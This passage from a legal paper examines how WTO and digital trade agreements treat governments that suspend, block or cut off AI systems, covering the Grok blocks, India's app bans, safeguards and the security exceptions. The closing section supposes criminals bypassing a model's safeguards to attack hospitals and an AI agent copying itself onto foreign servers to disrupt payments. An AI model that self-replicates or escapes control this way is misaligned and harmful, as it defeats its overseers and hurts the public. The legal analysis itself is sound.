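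Indonesia could favour its own chatbots without breaching the GATS because it has not committed to national treatment for the cross-border supply of computer services. The European Commission's *Request from the EC and its Member States to Indonesia* (2002), which sought improvements to Indonesia's schedule, records national treatment for cross-border supply as unbound for all the business services Indonesia had listed, including computer services. The request is old, but the negotiations it belonged to never produced new schedules. For a national treatment claim against Malaysia, the United States would need both a Malaysian commitment and a Malaysian service that had done the same thing as the suspended one and stayed online.

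Market access is the most serious claim. The Commission's request implies that Indonesia allows cross-border access in the computer services it has listed, except for government-funded projects, but it also says that Indonesia had listed only part of the sector. In telecommunications, Indonesia had made no commitment on online information and database retrieval, and a lawyer for Indonesia would argue that Grok belongs in that category. The Commission itself wanted the members to clarify what computer services covered because the technology was changing quickly.

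If Grok does fall in an open sector, the next question is whether blocking one chatbot is a quota. In *US–Gambling*, the WTO's adjudicators treated a total ban on a service as a quota of zero. But Indonesia and Malaysia blocked only one supplier, until it met a content rule that also applied to others. The panel in the gambling case distinguished limits on quantity from rules on quality, and the Grok blocks look much more like rules on quality. The American side could correctly answer that Grok's supply fell to zero during the block, but by that reasoning almost any enforcement order would be a breach, including revoking a fraudulent bank's licence.

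Malaysia has a strong record on domestic regulation. It gave notice, considered the replies, explained why they fell short and told the companies how to get the service back. The commission also called the block temporary and a "reasonable precautionary measure". Indonesia acted three days after announcing its investigation, before X had explained itself, but three days may be reasonable when people are making sexual images of real women and children. Both blocks were shorter than the 60 days of consultations that normally precede a panel. Most likely neither state needed an exception.

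### India's ban on Chinese apps

India's conduct in 2020 was much easier to challenge. On 29 June, two weeks after a border clash with China had killed 20 Indian soldiers, the government blocked 59 apps, including TikTok and WeChat. It cited section 69A of its Information Technology Act, which lets it block online content on grounds including sovereignty, defence and public order. The announcement did not name China, but all the apps had Chinese links, and later rounds of blocking brought the total above 200.

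The Chinese embassy in New Delhi called India's ban on Chinese apps selective and discriminatory, accused India of abusing the security exceptions, and said the ban was suspected of violating WTO rules. India had made few commitments on cross-border services in the 1990s, so China would have had trouble claiming a breach of market access or national treatment. But the duty of most-favoured-nation treatment does not depend on a country's schedule of commitments. If India blocked Chinese video apps but not American ones because of their origin, it probably breached that duty and needed the security exception to justify the ban.

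China never brought a WTO case against India's ban on TikTok, which has now lasted more than six years, though in October 2025 it filed a complaint there about Indian subsidies for electric cars and batteries. Presumably it expected India to win on security grounds, or at least to delay the case, and as a country that blocks Google and Facebook it had little to gain from a ruling on app bans. This suggests that even a long and openly selective suspension can go without a legal challenge when the affected country has its own reasons to avoid a ruling.

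### Bans that apply to everyone

A government that stops a dangerous system regardless of who made it is mostly safe from complaint under the GATT. Article XI forbids bans on imports, but if a state bans the sale of a product at home and stops the same product at the border, WTO law treats the border measure as part of the domestic rule. The test is then only whether imports are treated worse than like domestic products. A product's danger can affect whether it counts as "like" another. In a case about France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held in 2001 that a fibre's health risks bear on whether it is like a safer substitute. A state that ordered every household robot with a certain faulty model off the market, wherever the robot was made, would therefore not breach the GATT.

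The TBT Agreement is stricter, because a safety rule that treats everyone alike still breaches Article 2 if it restricts trade more than its aim requires. But the agreement covers only rules that set out a product's characteristics, so it applies to a general rule that robots must have an off switch and probably not to an order naming one model of robot. A state that skips advance notice for urgent reasons must still notify the other members and explain the urgency as soon as it adopts the rule.

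For services, treating domestic and foreign companies alike is a weaker defence. Chander's second example is a country that forbids insurers to let AI decide claims. The ban applies to all insurers, but foreign companies use AI more, and the country has opened its insurance market to companies that set up there. Chander thinks a complainant could challenge the ban as a quota of zero without proving discrimination, and could also argue that it favours domestic insurers in practice. The same would hold for a state that had opened its computer services market and then banned all AI companions or image generators.

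A general ban on an AI service avoids breaching the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) in two situations. In the first, the state never committed to open that sector to foreign suppliers, so it only has to treat foreign countries alike. In the second, the ban enforces a standard that a supplier can meet and then return to the market. A government has a good case that suspending one model until its developer fixes a flaw fits the second situation. It has no such case for an open-ended ban on a whole class of systems, and would need an exception. Governments that ban a class of AI systems, as some proposals for a ban on superintelligence would require, are therefore more exposed under the GATS than governments that stop one product at a time.

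### Cutting off foreign customers

In an export cut-off, such as the American order of June 2026, the supplier's country imposes the restriction rather than the customer's. The GATS covers measures affecting trade in services, which it defines to include supply from the territory of one member into the territory of another. An order that forbids such supply is therefore a measure affecting trade in services.

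A complainant would struggle to show a breach because most-favoured-nation treatment, national treatment and market access all protect "services and service suppliers of any other Member". For cross-border trade, the treaty defines a service of another member as one supplied from that member's territory. A model that runs in Virginia and answers a customer in Paris is an American service from an American supplier, and these duties do not protect the French customer, who only buys the service. A state's schedule likewise records how far it opens its own market, not what it undertakes to sell abroad.

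An export cut-off can still harm foreign suppliers, and then the GATS does apply. Suppose a London company sells American law firms contract-review software built on Claude. If the US government cuts off foreigners but not Americans, the London company loses the model while its American competitors keep it. Where the United States has promised national treatment for that kind of software service, this could be a breach, because the promise covers all measures affecting the supply of the service. The complaint would concern the company's sales in the United States, not its access to Claude as such, so it would help few of the people who lost the model.

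Ownership can also matter. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If Britain ordered it to stop serving anyone abroad but left a comparable British-owned laboratory alone, the United States could argue that Britain had treated an American supplier worse. This argument is not available when a state acts against its own leading companies, which is the more likely case in the United States or China.

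Unlike the GATS, the GATT forbids bans and quotas on exports as well as imports. Article XI covers restrictions that work through export licences, with a narrow allowance for temporary bans to relieve critical shortages. States have won cases under it, including one against China over rare earths in 2014. In 2022 a panel ruled against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, but Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. When China complained in December 2022 about US export controls on advanced chips, it relied chiefly on the rules for goods. That complaint has not led to a ruling.

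This result is odd for anyone who wants trade law to track danger. The United States needs an exception to stop selling chips to a country, which affects AI there only after months or years, but it may not need one to cut off the country's access to a hosted model, which has an effect within hours.

Trade law also affects states differently depending on where AI developers are. A country that hosts frontier developers can stop a system at the source for everyone and has few obligations to its trading partners when it does so. A country that only imports AI can block a system at the border, but users with a virtual private network may get around this, and the country may have to justify the block at the WTO. This has a safety advantage, since the government best able to stop a dangerous model is the one that trade law hinders least. For everyone else, losing access is a commercial risk with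 hardly any legal remedy. Retaliation under WTO rules depends in practice on a breach, so a country that withdrew trade benefits in response to a cut-off that breached no commitment would itself be breaking the rules.

### What digital trade agreements add

States have filled some of these gaps through regional agreements, 380 of which were in force in January 2026 (United States Studies Centre, 2026). Many of the newer ones have a chapter on digital trade. An influential model is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

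The CPTPP requires each member to treat digital products from the others no less favourably than other like digital products. A digital product is a computer program, text, image or similar item in digital form that is made for commercial sale or distribution and can be sent electronically. A footnote leaves open whether such items are goods or services. Weights downloaded from a commercial developer would probably qualify as digital products, so the dispute over whether they are goods or services matters much less between CPTPP members. The clause prohibits only discrimination, so a ban on all systems with the same flaw would comply.

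The CPTPP requires members to let businesses send information across borders electronically, unless a restriction serves a legitimate public policy aim, does not discriminate arbitrarily and goes no further than that aim requires. A block on a foreign chatbot stops prompts from leaving the country and answers from entering it, so the block arguably has to meet these conditions even if it also applies to domestic systems.

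The rule may also cover exports, because information leaving a country crosses the border just as information entering it does. If Japan cut off an Australian software company from a Japanese model, Australia could argue that Japan was stopping the company from receiving information it needed for its business. No tribunal has decided such a case, but the argument would be stronger than any available under the GATS. The United States left the pact in 2017, so other countries could not use this argument against it, and it could not have invoked the CPTPP against Malaysia over Grok.

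Trade rules on source code affect how a suspended AI system can return to the market. CPTPP members may not make access to the source code of mass-market software a condition for selling or using it. This might obstruct a regulator who wanted to inspect a model before lifting its suspension, although the model's weights probably fall outside the rule because they are numbers produced by training, not a program somebody wrote. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends the protection to algorithms but lets regulators demand access for a specific investigation. Bot Populi, a site critical of large technology companies, objects that any ban on requiring disclosure would weaken governments' ability to hold AI developers to account. The North American exception answers much of that objection for suspensions, because the regulator would normally have an investigation open.

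The newest text is the WTO's E-Commerce Agreement. The WTO can add it to its own rulebook only if no member objects, so 66 members, including Australia, decided at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 to bring it into force among themselves. The United States is not taking part. Earlier drafts would have banned governments from putting conditions on cross-border data transfers, but the United States dropped its support for such rules in 2023, and the final text has none. It also has no rules on source code or equal treatment of digital products. It deals mostly with matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and open government data.

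Bot Populi also objects that the agreement's security exception, borrowed from the GATT and the GATS, is far too narrow for the military use of AI or for attacks on critical infrastructure. This matters less for suspensions, because the 66 members took on almost no obligations that a suspension would breach. They did promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but suspending an AI system does not impose a customs duty.

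## Safeguards against import surges and payment crises

A government whose suspension of an AI system breaches a trade commitment needs a clause that excuses the breach. The oldest emergency clause in the trade system is GATT Article XIX, "Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products", which permits safeguards against import surges. EU law uses "safeguard" in a different sense, for national restrictions on risky products.

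### How a state imposes a safeguard

Article XIX is short, and governments stretched or ignored it for decades. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, set out a procedure for using it. A national authority must announce an investigation, hear importers, exporters and other interested parties, and publish its findings. It must show that imports of a particular product have risen, absolutely or relative to domestic production. It must also show that the domestic industry has suffered serious injury, meaning a "significant overall impairment" of its position, or that such injury is clearly imminent. The evidence includes market share, sales, output, profits and employment. The authority must then show that the imports caused the injury, and it may not attribute to them damage from other causes, such as a recession.

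Article XIX also requires that the surge result from "unforeseen developments" and from the state's own trade promises. States have read this requirement loosely. In 1951 a GATT working party accepted a change in hat fashions as unforeseen. The 1995 agreement leaves the requirement out. In *Emergency Safeguard Measures in the GATS*, a study for the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, Marconini (2005) welcomed the omission because the phrase had caused so much confusion. But the Appellate Body had already ruled in 1999 that the requirement survives, since Article XIX is still in force. An AI product would meet it easily, as nobody negotiating tariffs in the early 1990s foresaw one.

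A state must notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards when it opens an investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. Before acting, it must also offer talks to the main exporting countries. The measure must cover imports of the product from all countries except developing countries with very small shares of those imports.

A state may also impose a provisional safeguard before completing the full investigation if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair and a preliminary finding shows clear evidence of injury from imports. The provisional safeguard should be a tariff, and the state must promptly refund it if the full investigation doesn't confirm the preliminary finding.

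| Stage | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Provisional safeguard | 200 days, which count towards the total |
| First full period | Four years |
| Total with extensions | Eight years (ten for developing countries) |
| Easing | At regular intervals if the measure will last over a year, with a mid-term review if it lasts over three |
| Repeat on the same product | After a gap as long as the first measure, and at least two years; sooner for measures of 180 days or less |
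| Talks on compensation | 30 days; if they fail, exporting states may withdraw benefits of equal value |
| Protection from that withdrawal | Three years, if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules |

This rebalancing applies only to safeguards, so the United States avoids it by defending its steel tariffs as security measures. Other members disputed that position in the Committee on Safeguards in 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO*.

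### How safeguards fare when someone complains

States nearly always lose when their safeguards are challenged at the WTO. An early UNCTAD training module counted six panel reports on safeguards since 1995, all of which went to appeal. *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a scholarly article on the best-known of these disputes, concluded that any state using a safeguard faced the "near certainty of defeat" if another state challenged it. It blamed the Appellate Body for making the legal conditions largely incoherent.

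That record held until September 2021, when a panel upheld a US safeguard on solar panels. According to *The Solar Safeguards Panel Report* (2021), a commentary published that month, this was the first global safeguard to fully survive a panel's review. The panel accepted that US negotiators could not have foreseen China's industrial policies and five-year plans. China appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. In 2022 panels found fault with a US safeguard on washing machines and an EU safeguard on steel, so the solar ruling looks more like an exception than a change of course.

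Losing a WTO dispute hurts a government less than these results suggest, because the remedies don't cover past harm. President Bush imposed steel tariffs of up to 30 per cent in March 2002. The United States lost before the Appellate Body in November 2003, and he lifted the tariffs the next month, after some 20 months of protection. In the solar case, China requested a panel in July 2019. The dates in USTR's *WTO Panel Rejects China's Solar Safeguard Challenge* show that the ruling came about five months before the safeguard's first four years ran out, so a Chinese victory would have come too late to matter much.

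This presumably helps explain why governments still use safeguards. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 21 new investigations by June 2026, compared with 4 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. At that pace, 2026 would beat the record of 34, set in 2002. The products include rice, doors, tinplate and office paper, and none is an AI system.

### Why a safeguard cannot stop a dangerous AI system

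A safeguard depends on harm to competing domestic producers, not on how dangerous a product is. Suppose a foreign household robot has a faulty model that makes it injure people. If the robot sells badly, a government cannot use a safeguard against it, however many people it injures, because imports have not surged and no domestic robot maker has suffered. The government could use one against a safe robot that sold so well that domestic makers went bankrupt. To use one against the dangerous robot anyway, it would have to publish a report on domestic makers' lost sales.

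Safeguard remedies are also poorly suited to suspending an AI system. They make imports more expensive or scarcer for a while, and the Agreement on Safeguards assumes that the product stays on sale. A quota should not normally push imports below their average over the last three representative years. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered its suspension, so there was no such average to base a quota on. A 30 per cent tariff on a free open-weight model would be zero, even if the file counted as a good.

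A safeguard also applies only to imports, so it would not stop sales of an identical robot made domestically, and it does not apply to an export cut-off like the June order. Most importantly for AI, it covers only goods, so a chatbot hosted abroad falls outside it.

### The missing safeguard for services

GATS negotiators meant to fill that last gap. Article X calls for talks on "the question of emergency safeguard measures", with the results to take effect within three years of the WTO's founding in 1995. Members missed that deadline and several later ones. In March 2004, in their fifth decision on the matter, they agreed that the results would take effect no later than those of the wider services negotiations, which never produced any.

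Marconini describes a dispute over what the mandate required. Opponents of a safeguard argued that the mandate's use of the word "question" allowed negotiators to decide against one. Supporters replied that only an actual clause could "enter into effect". Opponents could also point out that the GATS already lets a state leave a sensitive sector out of its schedule.

Safeguards for services also posed real technical problems. A safeguard protects a domestic industry, but in services it is often unclear who belongs to that industry. An American bank's subsidiary in Jakarta employs Indonesians and pays Indonesian taxes, so a banking safeguard might have to protect or restrict it, depending on whether residence or ownership counts. Members also could not easily say which services are "like" one another. Limits on cross-border supply are hard to enforce as well. Marconini gives the example of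 a supplier who can no longer send work by courier and emails it instead.

Marconini, who favoured a safeguard, proposed letting each state choose its own definitions and justify them in detail. Marconini's best argument is that Article XIX would never have existed if its drafters had first had to answer every such question. Marconini also made the political argument that governments would promise more if they had an escape available afterwards. Our World Is Not for Sale's *ASEAN tables emergency safeguard proposal in GATS talks* reports that eight South-East Asian states proposed a draft. They included Indonesia and Malaysia, which later blocked Grok. In a doctoral thesis, Yazdani (2012) still called the talks a work in progress, and members have not agreed on a text since.

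Most of these technical difficulties would disappear if danger were the trigger. A regulator stopping a model that helps people attack power grids would not need to define the domestic chatbot industry or measure a surge. The regulator would still face the enforcement problem and the opponents' deeper worry about abuse. Danger is harder to measure than lost sales, so a clause based on it would probably worry opponents more.

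### Safeguards against AI job losses

The one direct proposal to use safeguards on AI concerns employment. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, argues that foreign AI could do to office workers what Chinese imports did to American factory workers, but faster and in many industries at once. Chen cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI affects nearly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, though this measures exposure, not job losses. Chen reasons that governments under pressure from job losses will restrict AI whatever the rules allow, so the WTO should give them a lawful way to do it, with time limits and published reasons.

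Existing safeguards would not work for suspending AI systems. They leave out services and apply product by product, while AI spreads through hundreds of products. Job losses scattered over many industries may not amount to serious injury in any one of them. Even within a single industry, employment is only one factor in judging injury, and a company that replaces half its staff with software may report record profits. By the time an authority finished its investigation, the workers might have left the occupation for good. A small country would also owe compensation to every exporting country it affected, or face rebalancing by much larger economies.

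Chen lists the WTO pledge against customs duties on electronic transmissions as one obstacle. The pledge has since lapsed for members outside the E-Commerce Agreement, so they may now put a tariff on foreign AI services.

Chen proposes a special AI safeguard for goods, services and mixtures of the two. It would drop the "unforeseen developments" condition, count actual or potential job loss as sufficient injury, apply across sectors and exempt developing countries from the compensation requirement. Chen also wants WTO members to treat AI that replaces workers differently from AI that assists them.

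The argument that governments will act anyway is persuasive, but the proposed clause is too loose. Potential job loss in any sector can trigger the safeguard, and some jobs are always at risk, so a state could nearly always invoke it. The distinction between replacing and assisting workers is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which one company uses to help its lawyers and another uses to replace them. Restricting imports also does little where domestic AI can replace the same workers. The proposal makes most sense for countries that buy nearly all their AI from abroad, which are also the ones Chen worries about most.

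None of this would help with a rapid suspension. Job losses build up over months or years, and Chen's remedy is time to adjust.

### Payment crises and the 2026 US surcharge

Trade agreements also have emergency clauses for a country running out of the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports. GATT Article XII lets the country limit imports to protect its reserves, and GATS Article XII lets it restrict trade in services, even in sectors it has promised to open. Restrictions under the GATS clause must be temporary, treat all members alike and end gradually as the crisis passes. A country in this position could lawfully limit payments for foreign AI subscriptions, but the danger a model poses is not a ground for restrictions under these clauses.

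President Nixon put a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on many imports in August 1971 and removed it that December, after other major economies agreed to a devaluation of the dollar. No statute had been written for such a surcharge, and a US court ruled in 1974 that the wartime law the government relied on did not authorise it. A higher court reversed that ruling in November 1975, but noted that future surcharges must comply with a narrower power Congress had since passed, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* sets out this history. Section 122 lets the president impose a surcharge of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious payment deficits, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends it.

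President Trump turned to Section 122 in February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. A 10 per cent surcharge took effect on 24 February, and the United States notified the WTO. A payments crisis was an unusual claim for the United States, which issues the currency that most other countries hold as reserves. The Court of International Trade, which hears US customs cases, ruled against the surcharge, but the appeal was still pending at the end of August, according to Strix's *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026* (2026), a customs broker's guide.

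Another broker's guide, Shapiro's *What Is Section 122?*, records that the surcharge nevertheless expired on schedule at 12:01 am on 24 July, when the 150 days were up. The time limit therefore ended the measure before the courts did, and long before a WTO panel could have ruled.

Importers got little relief when the surcharge ran out. Wiseman and Anderson (2026), in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries as his 10% levies*, reported that the administration was going ahead at the same time with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 countries. A week earlier Wiseman had described the plan to rebuild the tariffs under the same act's Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices and has no 150-day limit. The time limit ended the surcharge but did not stop the administration from turning to another section of the act.

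### What to copy from these clauses

The provisional safeguard is the most useful model for suspending AI systems. A state acts on clear preliminary evidence, notifies the other members beforehand, and then has 200 days to complete a proper investigation or drop the measure. The June order was fast but had none of these other features. But 200 days is too long to suspend an AI model that thousands of companies depend on. The refund would also be hard to replicate, because a government can return a tariff but not the customers that a software company lost while its product was down.

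The rules on evidence would also transfer well. An investigating authority must publish a report explaining its reasoning, but it may leave out confidential information and ask whoever supplied it for a summary that can be published. A regulator could handle the details of a jailbreak in the same way.

An AI clause should have a hard expiry date like Section 122's. The 2026 surcharge shows that it also needs a rule against reimposing a suspension under another power on the same facts. The safeguards agreement partly does this by requiring a gap before a state can protect the same product again. An AI clause would have to allow exceptions to the gap for new evidence, because a model could turn out to have a second, worse flaw a week after its suspension ends.

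The three-year protection from rebalancing is also worth copying, since it rewards states for following the procedure. The duty to offer compensation makes sense when a government shifts its own industry's troubles onto foreigners. It is not worth copying for AI, because a state that stops a dangerous system may be protecting foreigners too, and having to compensate them would make it hesitate.

A clause for AI should also drop the scheduled easing of restrictions. An industry can be expected to adjust a little each year, but a model does not become safer because six months have passed. Anthropic's models came back in stages as the company satisfied the government about them, and a clause for AI should likewise tie each step to evidence that satisfies the government.

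## The security exceptions

The security exceptions are for a state that believes it is in danger, so they suit an AI suspension much better than safeguards, which help a state whose industries are losing customers. The United States would almost certainly invoke the exceptions if another government challenged an order like the one of June 2026. But negotiators drafted them in 1947 with the Second World War in mind, and the main clause covers emergencies between states, whereas a dangerous AI model may threaten many countries without causing conflict between them.

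### What the clauses allow

Article XXI of the GATT has three paragraphs, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* alongside the later clauses modelled on it. Paragraph (a) lets a state keep information secret if it considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter, for example when the Security Council has ordered sanctions. Paragraph (b) is the one that states fight over. It says that nothing in the agreement prevents a state from taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action falls under one of three headings:

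- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or the materials they come from;
- (ii) it relates to "traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Article XIV bis of the GATS would apply to a hosted chatbot. Unlike Article XXI of the GATT, it has no heading for arms, only one for services supplied "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". It covers fusionable as well as fissionable materials. It also requires a state to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, "to the fullest extent possible", when it takes security measures and when it ends them.

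Article 73 of the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, copies the GATT wording. It could matter if a government required a developer to hand over trade secrets before it could put a model back online. Each clause excuses only breaches of its own agreement.

None of these clauses requires a state to treat all countries alike or to choose the measure that restricts trade least. That makes them attractive for justifying an order like Lutnick's, which sorted people by nationality.

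### Who decides whether there is an emergency

Everyone agrees that the words "which it considers" leave some judgement to the state, but they disagree about how much. The United States holds that the words apply to all of paragraph (b), so the state also decides whether there is an emergency. WTO panels have held that the state judges what is necessary, but a panel checks whether the action falls under one of the three headings.

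USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) sets out the American case at length, summarising the US defence against Norway's complaint about steel tariffs. The United States argues that because no "and" or "or" separates the three headings, each one belongs to the opening sentence, which leaves the judgement to the state. It also contrasts this wording with the general exceptions in Article XX, which use the word "necessary" without "which it considers". Finally, it cites WTO rules on disputes that apply where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" something, as evidence that the drafters knew how to provide for review when they wanted it.

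USTR also relies on the drafting history. The first American draft, in 1946, listed security with the other exceptions and lacked the phrase "it considers". In 1947 the United States moved security into its own article and added those words. A Dutch delegate worried about "a very big loophole", and the chairman answered that the atmosphere inside the new trade organisation would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. Australia dropped its objection after being assured that a state harmed by a security measure could still seek redress.

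On the American reading, that redress is a non-violation complaint. A panel may find that a lawful measure has deprived another state of benefits it could expect, and may estimate the loss, but may not call the measure a breach.

The first panel to interpret Article XXI, in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), accepted that the American reading was grammatically possible but rejected it. It reasoned that the three headings limit a state's discretion, which they could not do if the state decided for itself whether they applied. The panel added that a state's obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that state.

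It drew the opposite conclusion from the history. Before the United States tabled its text in July 1947, its delegates argued over whether any part of the exception should be open to review, and voted that some of it should be. An American delegate then told the other negotiators that a clause covering any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun".

In the later case *US–Origin Marking* (2022), the United States also argued that a state entitled to withhold information under paragraph (a) cannot be expected to prove an emergency under paragraph (b). The WTO panel replied that a right to withhold information makes sense only if someone can ask for it.

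The panels have the better argument. The American reading makes the list of headings only a guide for a state's own thinking, which is hard to square with how carefully the list is worded. The United States has also not relied fully on its own position. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that in the steel dispute it maintained that the clause was self-judging, then argued in its closing statements that there really was an emergency. The strongest American argument concerns the remedy. The 1947 negotiators do seem to have expected harmed states to claim compensation rather than a ruling that a security measure was illegal, and the panels gave this little weight. The United States now wants WTO members to settle the question by ending review of security claims altogether.

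### The test in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*

Ukraine complained in 2016 that Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail freight from crossing their shared border on its way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The freight had to detour through Belarus, and Russia banned the transit of some goods entirely. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine the matter, and did not try to show that its restrictions complied with the GATT.

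The panel first asked whether an emergency in international relations existed as a matter of fact. It defined such an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count unless they raise defence interests or threaten law and public order.

Russia was so reluctant to discuss the war that it called the situation a "hypothetical question" and pointed the panel to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel found enough other evidence of an emergency, since the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016 and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel did not need to decide who had caused the emergency.

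The panel then checked the dates, because an action "taken in time of" an emergency has to happen while the emergency lasts. Russia had introduced its restrictions between November 2014 and July 2016, well inside that period.

The panel next defined essential security interests as those that concern a state's basic functions, namely protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state may generally define its own, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the emergency is from war or a collapse of public order, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting. Russia had explained very little, but the panel called its explanation "minimally satisfactory" because a war on the border made the interest obvious.

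The last requirement is that the measure must not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe the state adopted it to protect that interest. Russia's restrictions on traffic across a border in conflict easily met this requirement. Russia alone could then judge whether they were necessary, and the panel did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

Russia therefore won the case, although the panel had rejected its argument about review. Neither side appealed. When WTO members adopted the report, Russia and Ukraine both welcomed it, while the United States called it "seriously flawed" and complained that the panel had made Russia's arguments for it.

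The first commentators were unsure how strict the panel's standard was. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a blog post published the day the report came out, suggested that heightened tension was a low standard, which any of several American military operations abroad would meet. Its author expected the United States to have more trouble connecting those operations to its steel tariffs.

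### What the later panels added

Panels have since applied the test in six more reports, four of them on the same US tariffs.

| Dispute | Measure | Security defence | What became of the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (April 2019) | Limits on Ukrainian freight | Succeeded | Members adopted it on 26 April 2019 |
| *Saudi Arabia–IPRs* (June 2020) | Denial of legal protection to a Qatari broadcaster | Succeeded in part | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void; Qatar ended the case in April 2022 after the two states made up |
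| *US–Steel and Aluminium* (four reports, December 2022) | Tariffs of 25 and 10 per cent | Failed | The United States appealed into the void |
| *US–Origin Marking* (December 2022) | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | Failed | The United States appealed into the void in January 2023 |

In the Saudi case, the pirate broadcaster beoutQ was retransmitting sports broadcasts that belonged to the Qatari company beIN. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar on 5 June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. Japan objected that a state cannot prove an emergency by pointing to its own decision to break off relations. The panel still relied on the break, together with the accusations and similar steps by other states. A government can therefore, to some extent, create the emergency it invokes.

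The panel tested each Saudi measure separately. Stopping Saudi lawyers from working for beIN fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris, but failing to prosecute beoutQ did not, because a prosecution required no contact with any Qatari and the piracy also hurt European football bodies. This is the only report in which a panel found an emergency and still rejected part of the defence because the measure was unrelated to the emergency.

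The steel cases were decided on the first requirement. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained about President Trump's 2018 tariffs. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), the United States had pointed mainly to the crisis caused by global excess steel production. The panel in China's case did not find that the tariffs came "in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (WTO, 2022). Third World Network reported that the four panels told the United States to bring its measures into line with WTO rules. Kobayashi (2024) explains in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* that members never adopted the report in China's case because the United States appealed.

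*US–Origin Marking* matters most for AI because it contains the closest reading of the word "emergency". After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required importers to label goods from the territory as Chinese. The United States defined an emergency broadly, as a dangerous situation in political or economic contact between nations that arises unexpectedly and needs urgent attention.

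The panel compared the English text with the French and Spanish versions, which refer to grave international tension, and concluded that an emergency requires "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. But it declined to say that an emergency must always involve defence or military interests, and it accepted that a war between two countries could be an emergency for a third.

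The state relying on the clause must identify the heading it is using and prove that it applies. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, list the facts that counted against the United States. No country had broken off diplomatic or economic relations with China or Hong Kong, and US measures affected only some areas. They doubt that better evidence would have helped the United States.

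The US government kept the "made in China" labels on Hong Kong products after the WTO ruled against them. Its trade spokesman said it would "not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO", as quoted in Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*.

Later panels can still draw on the reasoning of an unadopted report. A government defending an AI suspension would therefore cite the Russian case, which refers to heightened tension, and its opponent would cite the Hong Kong case. The Russian report has better formal standing because members adopted it.

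### Three kinds of AI emergency

Suppose a hostile state's intelligence service uses a chatbot hosted in a third country to plan attacks on its neighbour's power stations, and the neighbour blocks the chatbot. If the two are at war or close to it, the neighbour has a strong defence. It acted during the conflict, its power supply is plainly an essential interest, and blocking a tool used to plan the attacks plausibly protects it. The chatbot's home country would bring the complaint and may be on good terms with both sides, but the emergency need not involve the complaining state.

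The same conduct in peacetime is harder to fit within the exception. States that trade and exchange ambassadors also hack one another, and a panel following *US–Origin Marking* would want evidence that relations had nearly broken down. A sabotage operation that killed people might meet that standard, but stealing documents probably would not.

Secrecy adds a difficulty, because a government often knows who is behind an attack only from intelligence it won't disclose. The panel in the Hong Kong case left open the possibility that a state could cite its right to secrecy to explain a gap in the evidence, but it did not say that the gap would then count in the state's favour.

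Criminals acting without any state's involvement might bypass a model's safeguards and use it to shut down hospitals in thirty countries. This would be an emergency by any ordinary standard, but the affected governments might be on excellent terms and working together to find the culprits. On the reading in *US–Origin Marking*, it would not be an emergency in international relations. A government's best reply would be to cite the phrase "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" and the Russian panel's remark that a war can be a conflict between a government and private armed groups. That argument might work for attacks so severe that public order began to collapse, but it would be weak for a wave of extortion.

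The exception might also apply if the model's home government refused to help and the refusal caused a serious rupture between the two governments. Because the exception would depend on that rupture, a government whose partners cooperated would have no defence, even if its hospitals were in the same trouble.

The third possibility is an AI system that does damage without anyone directing it, for example an agent that copies itself onto servers in many countries and disrupts payments. Such a system is not a participant in international relations in any sense the panels have used, so the harm alone would not qualify. The harm could still lead to a qualifying emergency, for instance if the agent got into a military network and the victim mistook it for an enemy attack. But a government should be able to stop the software lawfully before it causes a diplomatic crisis.

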